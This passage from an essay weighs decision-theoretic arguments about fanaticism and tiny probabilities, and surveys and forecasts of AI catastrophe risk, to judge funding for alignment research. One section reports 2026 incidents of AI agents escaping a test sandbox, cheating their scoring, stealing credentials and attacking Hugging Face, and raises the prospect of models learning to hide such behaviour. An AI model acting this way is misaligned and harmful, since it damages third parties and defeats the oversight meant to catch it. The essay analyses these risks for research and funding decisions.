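Wilkinson's continuum argument uses a similar series of swaps to defend fanaticism. He starts with one life saved for certain, moves to 10^10 lives saved with probability 0.999999, and continues in the same way. After about 21 million steps, the chance of success is below one in a billion. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the certainty at the start. Wilkinson grants that someone could avoid this conclusion by rejecting a step, and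 might not mind doing so. The rest of his case aims to show that rejecting fanaticism has more serious drawbacks.

### The price of refusing a swap

One way to make refusal look hard to justify is to divide the loss into small steps. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person may prefer this to a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now change the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100, and 999 people the other time, which is plainly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one, which is better again. After 1,000 changes, the raffle offers a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people and a 0.1 percent chance of a win that saves nobody. The timid person has to either refuse one of the changes or give up their preference for the original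 raffle.

Wilkinson's related argument about scale assumes that multiplying all the lives in both options by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose someone would give up saving one person for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving some large enough number, but would never give up saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. This person breaks that rule, because multiplying the lives in both options of the first choice by 1,000 reverses their preference. They could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest certain gain for such a chance, but Wilkinson shows that at some point they would then have to let a tiny difference in probability outweigh an astronomical difference in the number of people saved.

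The objection he considers more serious is that avoiding fanaticism can make a donor's choice between two charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which would be odd because the donor can't change it. Suppose the donor avoids fanaticism by treating value as levelling off towards a ceiling. If the ancient Egyptians were numerous and happy, total value is already nearer the ceiling, and a large prize adds less than it otherwise would. The donor may therefore need to know how many ancient Egyptians there were, and how happy they were, before choosing between bednets and positronium.

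An opponent of fanaticism could reply that a known amount of value elsewhere should never affect the ranking. Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about Egypt then causes a similar problem. Suppose the donor's uncertainty about how much value ancient Egypt contained covers a huge range, and consider the chance that the total value of history reaches some particular level. Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall short by no more than one life, which has a low probability, say one in 10,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a vast prize can make the difference even if the total would have fallen far short. If the probability of a shortfall is one half, the gamble makes the difference with probability one in 2,000, five times that of saving the life.

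For some very wide distributions, the gamble gives at least as good a chance as the certainty of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Under the principle of stochastic dominance, which few philosophers deny, this makes the gamble the better option. A donor who ranks the gamble no higher than the bednets when they know what happened in Egypt may therefore have to prefer it when they don't know what happened there.

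Wilkinson adds a further case about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists understand less well. The donor could spend years finding out exactly how much value it contained. They already know that, whatever they found, they would then judge the gamble no better than the bednets. Yet until they have done the research, they must prefer the gamble. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, and worse than accepting fanaticism.

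These arguments depend on how wide people's uncertainty is. Wilkinson concedes that a person may know enough about ancient Egypt to avoid the problem. But he cites an argument that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to favour many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably some with much smaller chances. Perhaps remote facts should also sometimes matter. People deciding whether to risk the Earth's future might reasonably be more careful if no other planet has life than if a million others do.

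### The price of accepting every swap

Fanatics also face problems, as a coin game shows. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and a bronze ticket saves 2 people if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected number saved is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite, although the ticket always saves a finite number of people. A person who maximises expected value therefore prefers an unused bronze ticket to any result it could produce.

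Now suppose this person can choose a silver ticket, which saves twice as many people as a bronze one for the same tosses, or a gold ticket, which saves twice as many as silver. Anyone who chooses gold will see the result of the tosses and may then exchange the ticket for a bronze one with a fresh coin. The person knows they would make the exchange whatever the result, so they would end up with bronze if they chose gold. They therefore choose silver, even though taking gold and keeping it would have saved twice as many people on every possible sequence of tosses.

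The game is a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which is about 300 years old. Beckstead and Thomas argue that similar problems arise for anyone who is reckless, including people who don't maximise expected value. They also argue that reckless people must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite prize to any finite good, though it is unclear how much this would affect ordinary decisions.

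A fanatic can reply that nobody will ever sell them a bronze ticket, and that infinite quantities cause trouble for many otherwise sensible principles. That is a fair reply to the coin game, but a less convincing defence of the general claim that no probability is too small, because that claim applies to imaginary cases as well as real ones.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

A seemingly simpler approach is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter in 1714. The naturalist Buffon later endorsed a single cut-off for all decisions, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea.

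Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. The rule that people may ignore outcomes with probability 0 must therefore also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities close enough to 0. Monton argues that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well for a person who faces the same bet often enough, but nobody can expect to live long enough to win a bet with a one-in-a-trillion chance. Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the world goes, and countless people make decisions that affect it. If enough of them take very unlikely bets, some will succeed.

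He replies to Smith that margins of error accumulate. If a person may ignore probabilities below e because they are close enough to 0, the same tolerance should let them ignore probabilities below 2e, then 3e, and eventually all probabilities. Smith's argument also doesn't require a single cut-off like Buffon's. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the cut-off for any choice with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of the least likely outcome. That version ignores none of the outcomes in such a choice, so it is compatible with fanaticism.

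Intuition is a poor guide to where the cut-off should be, because people ignore probabilities they shouldn't. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In others, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

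Any fixed cut-off has further problems, even if everyone agrees on the number. If it is one in a million, then in a lottery with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, every outcome is below the cut-off, and a person can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas add that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is above the cut-off, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-10,000 risk of death every day for ten years has about a 31 percent chance of dying from it.

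Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. A person ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, sets aside a small share of the probability at each end, and uses those extremes only to break ties. This works for the ten-million-ticket lottery and doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. But it is still a form of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas consider it an especially implausible one.

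### How much credence the dominating theory has

Philosophers also use "fanaticism" for a problem about moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50 percent chance that four people are still in the left room. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, under which going left scores −1 and going right scores −2, since going left saves more people in expectation. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of strict duties, under which going left scores −10,000, because it abandons the visible person, and going right scores −1,000.

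If the robot weights each theory's score by its credence in that theory, the left room gets 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000), or −100.99, and the right room gets −11.98. The robot goes right because the theory in which it has only 1% credence assigns scores that are much larger in magnitude.

Szabo and colleagues define this kind of fanaticism by degree. A rule for combining moral theories is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions one starts with, one can add new theories with a total credence of at most k that override the others and determine the final ranking. The smaller the k for which this is possible, the worse the rule. They call a rule Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small, and weighting each theory's scores by one's credence in it is one such rule.

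They also prove that a rule can be less fanatical. Before taking the average, the robot could discard the most extreme scores for each action, up to a credence of, say, 0.1 at each end. Theories with a total credence of 0.1 or less then can't dominate in this way, although theories with slightly more still can. Or the robot could use the median score, which rules out fanaticism completely. But then a theory with a credence above 0.5 determines every decision, even if the result is a catastrophe according to another theory with a credence of 0.49.

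An unlikely theory can decide a choice without making it fanatical. Suppose two theories, each with a credence of nearly one half, disagree and their scores cancel out. Szabo and colleagues think it reasonable for a third theory with a credence of 0.01 to break the tie. They call a rule fanatical only if an unlikely theory can dominate the decision whatever the other theories are, much as Wilkinson's definition covers every probability rather than a single bet.

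The definition concerns moral theories, not factual probabilities. The robot's 0.01 is its credence in a view about duties, while the 50 percent chance that the room is empty is a separate, factual probability. A robot that used the median would still follow its utilitarian theory, and so would pursue a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people. A person can therefore avoid fanaticism when weighing moral theories and still be fanatical when weighing factual probabilities.

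### Small changes and circular preferences

Wilkinson's definition compares a certainty with a long shot, but most real choices are different. A voter's preferred candidate might already have a 50 percent chance of winning, and one more vote might raise that chance by one in ten million. Neither election result is improbable; only the vote's effect on the probability is tiny. Tail discounting doesn't justify ignoring that effect, because the change is in the middle of the range of outcomes.

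Someone who wants to resist all tiny chances of vast gains therefore needs a broader form of anti-fanaticism. They might adopt the rule that saving one extra person for certain is always better than raising the probability of any other benefit by one in a thousand. But a series of changes that each count as improvements under this rule can end where it began. Suppose a draw has 1,000 equally likely tickets, each of which would save 1,000 people. The first change adds one person to every ticket and takes 1,000 people off ticket 1. By the rule, the draw is now better, because one extra person is saved for certain and the loss is only a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 1,000 more. The second change adds one person to every ticket again and takes 1,000 off ticket 2, and so on through ticket 1,000. By then every ticket has gained 1,000 people and lost 1,000, so the draw is exactly as it was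 at the start.

A person with circular preferences might pay a dollar for each change and end up with the draw they started with, 1,000 dollars poorer. With a threshold of one in a billion, completing the circle would take about a billion changes, so nobody is likely to exploit it. But thinking that a draw is better than itself is still incoherent.

Putting a ceiling on value avoids fanaticism without creating circular preferences, but it still lets tiny changes in probability decide some choices. If the world will probably end up close to the ceiling, one more life adds almost no value, so a very small reduction in the risk of catastrophe can be worth more. This makes the view a weaker form of anti-fanaticism than many of its supporters probably want.

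### Between the extremes

If both extremes lead to trouble, rationality may not require either. Permissivism is the view that a range of attitudes to long shots can be rational. A permissivist may cap how much any outcome counts, at any level they like, as long as better outcomes always count for more. They will refuse most long shots if the cap is low, but will act almost exactly like someone who maximises expected value if it is far above anything at stake in real life.

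Permissivism in this form still rules out unlimited fanaticism as irrational, because of cases like the gold ticket, and the broad form of anti-fanaticism, because it leads to circular preferences. But it leaves more room on the fanatical side. Given any finite list of options, a permissivist can rank them just as a fanatic would, since a high enough ceiling makes no difference to the ranking. The thousand changes to the draw are also a finite list, but nobody can rationally rank them as the broad anti-fanatic does.

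A permissivist can also have no settled view on some comparisons, such as whether a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous good is better than saving a village. But their choices over time can't add up to a plan plainly worse than another they could have followed. For example, if they turn down one prize to wait for another, they can't later accept something plainly worse than the prize they turned down.

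This view has drawbacks. A permissivist who puts a ceiling on value has to accept some of what Wilkinson says about ancient Egypt. They also can't call it irrational to give up a certain and very good future for a 1 in 10^100 chance of a much better one, though most people would call that mad. Permissivism also offers little guidance, since two donors could agree on every probability and on the value of every outcome, yet one could rationally buy bednets while the other funded positronium research, whose possible payoff is large but finite. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe may narrow the range of rational choices in practice, because it can make the gamble stochastically dominate the safer option, and permissivists also accept stochastic dominance.

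## How probable hard alignment is thought to be

The defenders' reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging depends on how well supported their figure of 10 to 50 percent for hard alignment is. Most of the published estimates that seem to support it are for a different probability, usually that of AI wiping out humanity.

### From hard alignment to p(doom)

p(doom) differs from the probability that alignment is hard partly because it also depends on whether governments stop dangerous projects and whether someone uses an obedient AI system to kill people on purpose. Other estimates are conditional. They give the chance of a catastrophe if very advanced AI arrives, and leave open how likely it is to arrive. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of such AI by 2040, and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if it comes, has a p(doom) of 10 percent for that date. A headline could give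 either 10 or 25 percent as this person's view of the danger.

The three-world example shows how to get from one number to the other. The funder's credences were 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the chances of failure in those worlds were 1, 50 and 99 percent. If every failure is a catastrophe and AI causes catastrophes in no other way, then:

p(doom) = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.206

So this funder gives 30 percent to "hard or worse" and has a p(doom) of about 21 percent.

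The two numbers can be much further apart. Suppose the funder now thinks researchers would fail only 5 percent of the time in the hard world. Then p(doom) falls to about 12 percent, while the credence in "hard or worse" stays at 30 percent. If the funder also believes that governments would stop anyone from building the dangerous systems in 19 out of 20 near-hopeless cases, p(doom) falls to about 2 percent. A person can therefore think extinction from AI is unlikely and still think there is a substantial chance that alignment is hard.

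A person's p(doom) implies a minimum credence in hard worlds but no maximum. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 10 percent, all of it from misalignment, and they think 1 percent of easy worlds end in catastrophe. Even if every hard world ended in catastrophe, they would need a credence of about 9 percent in hard worlds. If half of the hard worlds did, they would need 18 percent, and if one in eight did, 78 percent. The minimum disappears if the person is mostly worried about terrorists or dictators, because those dangers don't require alignment to be hard.

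### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

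AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent on the same question. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three wordings of the question, from 1,489 people in total. Of these, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

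The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. Grace and colleagues had already found in 2023 that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent even if fairly few of them change their answers.

The 10 percent median should not be read as the profession's credence in hard alignment, because the question has no deadline, counts permanent loss of power as well as extinction, and covers every way in which AI might bring either about. A researcher who answered 10 percent could have been thinking of misaligned systems, engineered viruses or an unshakeable dictatorship. Other answers suggest that many were not thinking only of misalignment. Portfolio reports that 46 percent thought powerful AI with badly set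 goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information such as deepfakes. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher could consistently give existential risk a 10 percent chance and name a different main concern, since most people's main worry isn't the worst thing they can imagine.

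### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events in the near future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited 80 of them and 89 experts to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants worked through four stages over several months and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

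*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, from all causes together. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12 percent among AI experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. Individual answers varied far more. Even without the seven people who put extinction from AI at exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent. For people at the bottom of that range, paying to prevent such an extinction would be a bet on a tiny probability.

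The Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, who were all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers looked for short-term questions whose answers might settle the disagreement, but one of the best they found would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

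The same two groups gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very widespread misery. So the sceptics didn't find disaster absurd. Their 0.12 percent probably reflects doubts about how soon very capable AI will arrive and how badly things would go, as well as doubts about misalignment. Neither that figure nor the concerned group's 20 percent is therefore an estimate of how probable hard alignment is.

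Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer expert panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures are 5 percent and 10 percent. The experts' risk estimates therefore depend heavily on the rate of progress they are told to assume.

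The Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for that question, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters still give much lower estimates. But superforecasters aren't generally less worried about AI than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance of an event before the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, and the median expert gave 62 percent. Some forecasters thought that such accidents would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, governments would push developers to do more than they do now, and ordinary caution might be enough to handle a problem that looks hard today.

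Even a catastrophe on that scale would fall far short of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would need some further way to kill the survivors. Anyone whose case rests on the loss of all future generations therefore can't simply use the panel's 10 percent figure.

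### The many meanings of 10 percent

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). His former colleague Hubinger then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view rather than Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. He also said that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and were not clearly on track to get one.

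Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10 percent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10 percent and called that number absurdly high, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

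Some other 10 percent estimates have little to do with extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report for which more than 270 experts estimated a 10 percent chance that AI causes over a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses.

| Who gives about 10 percent | To what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | No deadline | None |
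| Hubinger (more than 10 percent) | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | None |
| Median expert on the Institute's 2026 panel | AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | AI progress is rapid |
| Experts in the report described by NDTV | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | No further safeguards |

These numbers don't confirm one another, though someone who sees them in the news over a few weeks could easily think they do. A disaster that costs 100 billion dollars is far less severe than the end of humanity, and an estimate for the next five years can't confirm one for the rest of the century.

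Higher estimates also come with different conditions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about half. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time horizon, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's figure assumes no intervention, he may well think the actual risk is lower. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

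Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the most pessimistic end of the range. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, which implies that those methods are hopelessly inadequate for alignment. Because the claim is conditional on such a system being built, a funder could accept it fully and conclude that the money should go to preventing anyone from building one. Soares goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where he calls extinction the most likely outcome.

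The optimists are also answering different questions. Cohen expects methods that suit today's smaller problems to work for the catastrophic ones too, which is a view about alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* relies on early, trustworthy AI agents to solve the remaining problems. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News that making a virus that could wipe out humanity would take far more than a design from a language model, since the sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. A badly misaligned AI system could still fail for that reason, so Xing's argument is a reason to lower p(doom) but not the probability of hard alignment.

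Anthropic's 2023 statement is closer to what funders need to know. It describes an intermediate scenario, roughly a hard world, in which advanced AI could plausibly lead to catastrophe but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic treats this scenario, along with a more optimistic and a more pessimistic one, as an open possibility and gives no probabilities. If the "more than 10 percent" given by Hubinger, one of its researchers, comes entirely from misalignment, the arithmetic above implies that his credence in hard worlds is at least 9 percent, and probably a good deal higher, since he also considers an Apollo-sized problem very possible.

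### What the events of 2026 show about difficulty

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that an outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat it. Financial Express describes an August experiment in which a model had learned to exploit weaknesses in its reward system. During later tests, it broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

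These are failures of roughly the methods that would have to work in an easy world. But by August 2026, AI systems working as automated researchers had mitigated some known alignment failures, which is encouraging for people who expect AI to help align its successors. The shelved model can be taken as evidence for either side. Training did not make it behave, but testing caught the problem and the company held the model back, as developers would in a world where ordinary caution is enough.

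Such events should change a person's credence in hard worlds only to the extent that they are more likely in one kind of world than in the other. As an invented example, suppose a person starts with a credence of 30 percent in hard worlds. They think incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if alignment is hard, and a 60 percent chance if it is easy, because easy problems also cause accidents before anyone fixes them. The incidents multiply the odds of a hard world by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the credence to 39 percent. If they also think success in mitigating known failures had a 60 percent chance in a hard world and an 80 percent chance in an easy one, that success multiplies the odds by 0.75, and the credence falls to about 33 percent. Two striking pieces of news can therefore leave a careful person's credence almost unchanged.

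Success in fixing known failures is weak evidence about unknown ones. Someone has already noticed the known failure and has a test for it, so an automated researcher can try many remedies and keep whichever scores best. In Hubinger's account, the hard part begins when people can no longer tell good work from bad, and then there may be no reliable score to aim at. Mathematics offers a preview of this, since AI systems already answer problems that had been open for decades, as the Los Angeles Times notes. But mathematics is an easier case than alignment, because software can check a proof written in a formal language, and nobody has a similar checker for a plan to align a superintelligence.

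The failures have the same limitation, because they did not test much more capable systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a record that investigators could read, and developers can train against behaviour they can see. Such training may keep working as systems improve, or it may teach more capable systems to leave no record. Someone who expects it to keep working will regard the summer of 2026 as a set of harmful but useful lessons, while someone who expects systems to learn concealment will think the problem was easier to spot then than it will be again.

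### Big bang, low bar

A funder who accepts all this uncertainty may still say it doesn't matter, because no reasonable estimate is low enough to make this a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2009) made the general argument in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He argues that Pascal's wager fails because the probability that Pascal's particular God exists is extremely small, and because other gods, no less likely, might punish the same belief. An argument with a large payoff and a reasonable probability has neither problem, so he thinks people are wrong to reject an argument just because its payoff is enormous.

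The philosopher Huw Price applies similar reasoning to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. He doesn't claim that doomsday is likely, but he thinks that wrongly ignoring such a risk would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss it.

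Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned for months that rubber seals on the booster rockets might fail, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to go ahead, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten humanity, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he estimates at one serious accident per 10 million flights.

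This standard is strict, but much looser than matching expected deaths would require. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing seven people is 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. For a risk to all eight billion people alive to carry the same number of expected deaths, its probability would have to be about one in 100 trillion. If future generations count as well, the threshold falls further with every extra person, until no probability is low enough to ignore and the principle becomes very like the fanaticism that Wilkinson defends.

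Price considers it a reasonable objection that his principle might seem to forbid almost anything if someone claims it could cause a large enough catastrophe. He answers that we should rely on the experts who raise the alarm, and that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". To the complaint that no statistics support these probabilities, he replies that NASA's engineers had no large trials either. People who manage risks often have to use rough, disputed numbers from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

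The principle is most convincing as a rule about which dangers deserve attention. A one-in-1,000 chance of extinction would be an excellent reason to investigate AI, and perhaps to regulate it. But a funder would need to know more before paying for any particular piece of research, since a serious danger can have many useless remedies. The comparison with *Challenger* is also somewhat generous to AI forecasters. The engineers had helped to design the part they were worried about and could name the seal and the temperature, while most people who give a p(doom) cannot point to anything so specific. Price acknowledges that the engineers' expertise was exceptionally clear-cut, but his defence against Pascal's mugger depends on AI experts judging such risks well enough that it matters little that their probabilities are only "claimed".

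### Whether the credences are inflated

People learn to give good probabilities by making many predictions and checking how often they were right, which nobody has been able to do for human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid becoming like religious arguments. Her standard is hard to apply to warnings about a disaster that would leave nobody to check the result. But she is right that a forecaster who says 10 percent risks very little, because the world surviving the decade would be consistent with that forecast.

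The surveys contain evidence that such answers are sensitive to wording. In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The questions are close in meaning, but the answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. If rewording a question about jobs can change a forecast that much, rewording a question about extinction might also change the answers a lot.

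Worried people may also be more willing to answer. About 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied in 2023, and about 10 percent in 2024. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry much about AI had not opened the survey. Katja Grace, who leads the project, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. At worst, if every researcher who ignored the 2024 survey would have answered zero, the mean would fall from 18.3 percent to just under 2 percent. That is a much lower headline figure, but still far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. Some of them are among the most worried.

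Interviews have a stronger version of the same problem. Irving's and Nanda's estimates come from a series by Palisade Research, which campaigns about AI risk. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who was also interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. It isn't obvious whether that would bias an estimate of the risk up or down, since talk of enormous power might attract investors but talk of extinction might also attract regulators.

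Estimates can also spread from one person to another without any new evidence. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written, and that they may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist. The experiment shows that close agreement on 10 percent can arise without independent judgements, though it doesn't show that this happens among people. After a month in which newspapers repeated the figure almost daily, a researcher's estimate of 10 percent may provide less new evidence than it seems to.

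None of this proves that the estimates are too high. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they may underestimate the chance of something unprecedented. Someone who can't tell which group to trust has to combine the two estimates, and the result depends heavily on the method. A plain average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7 percent because it treats a change from 0.1 to 1 percent as about as large as a change from 1 to 10. Neither result is tiny, and even someone who trusted the sceptics nine times as much as the concerned group would get about 2 percent from a weighted average.

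The reply to the charge of fanaticism therefore holds even if these estimates are much too high. If people who give hard alignment a probability of 20 percent should give it 2 percent, or even 0.2 percent, that is still within the range in which they buy insurance and wear seat belts. The case for preferring hard worlds is more sensitive to overestimates. Given the chances of success in the three-world example, extra research is better directed at the easy world once the probability of the hard world drops below about 4 percent. A funder whose estimate of 20 percent is ten times too high would therefore be wrong to prefer the hard world, although the bet would not be Pascalian.

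## How small the probability becomes for a single grant

Someone can think there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard and still doubt that 10 million dollars would help. In the example at the start, the foundation put the probability of a hard world at 30 percent, but it gave the theory team only a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning failure into success there. The bet looks Pascalian because of the 1 in 10,000 figure, which no survey of AI researchers covers.

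### Four conditions for the grant to matter

The difference a grant makes is how much it changes the probability of a good outcome. The foundation could estimate this by multiplying four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers are invented.

1. Alignment is hard: 0.3.
2. The team's approach is sound, so the finished theory would prevent a catastrophe: 0.05.
3. The theory is ready in time and developers use it: 0.2.
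4. The grant is decisive, meaning that without it the theory would have come too late or not at all, and nothing else would have prevented the catastrophe: 0.01.

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00003

The result is 3 in 100,000, and the last three probabilities account for the 1 in 10,000.

The first three multiply to 3 in 1,000. This is the chance that alignment is hard and that developers are using a sound theory in time, whoever paid for it. A hopeful team could easily present it as the value of the grant, but another foundation might have funded the team, or the team might have finished anyway on less money. Other researchers might have solved the problem in a different way. In the three-world example, the field found what it needed in half of the hard worlds before anyone added extra research.

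A chain like this can come out too low or too high. It leaves out other ways the theory could help, such as failing as a solution but showing that a planned system is dangerous, so that the developer waits. The result also depends on how many steps someone lists, and a critic who lists enough of them can make almost any plan look hopeless. Suppose a critic replaces the third condition with four: the team finishes the theory, it finishes in time, developers notice, and they accept its drawbacks. A probability of 0.5 for each sounds generous, but the four multiply to about 0.06, less than a third of the original 0.2.

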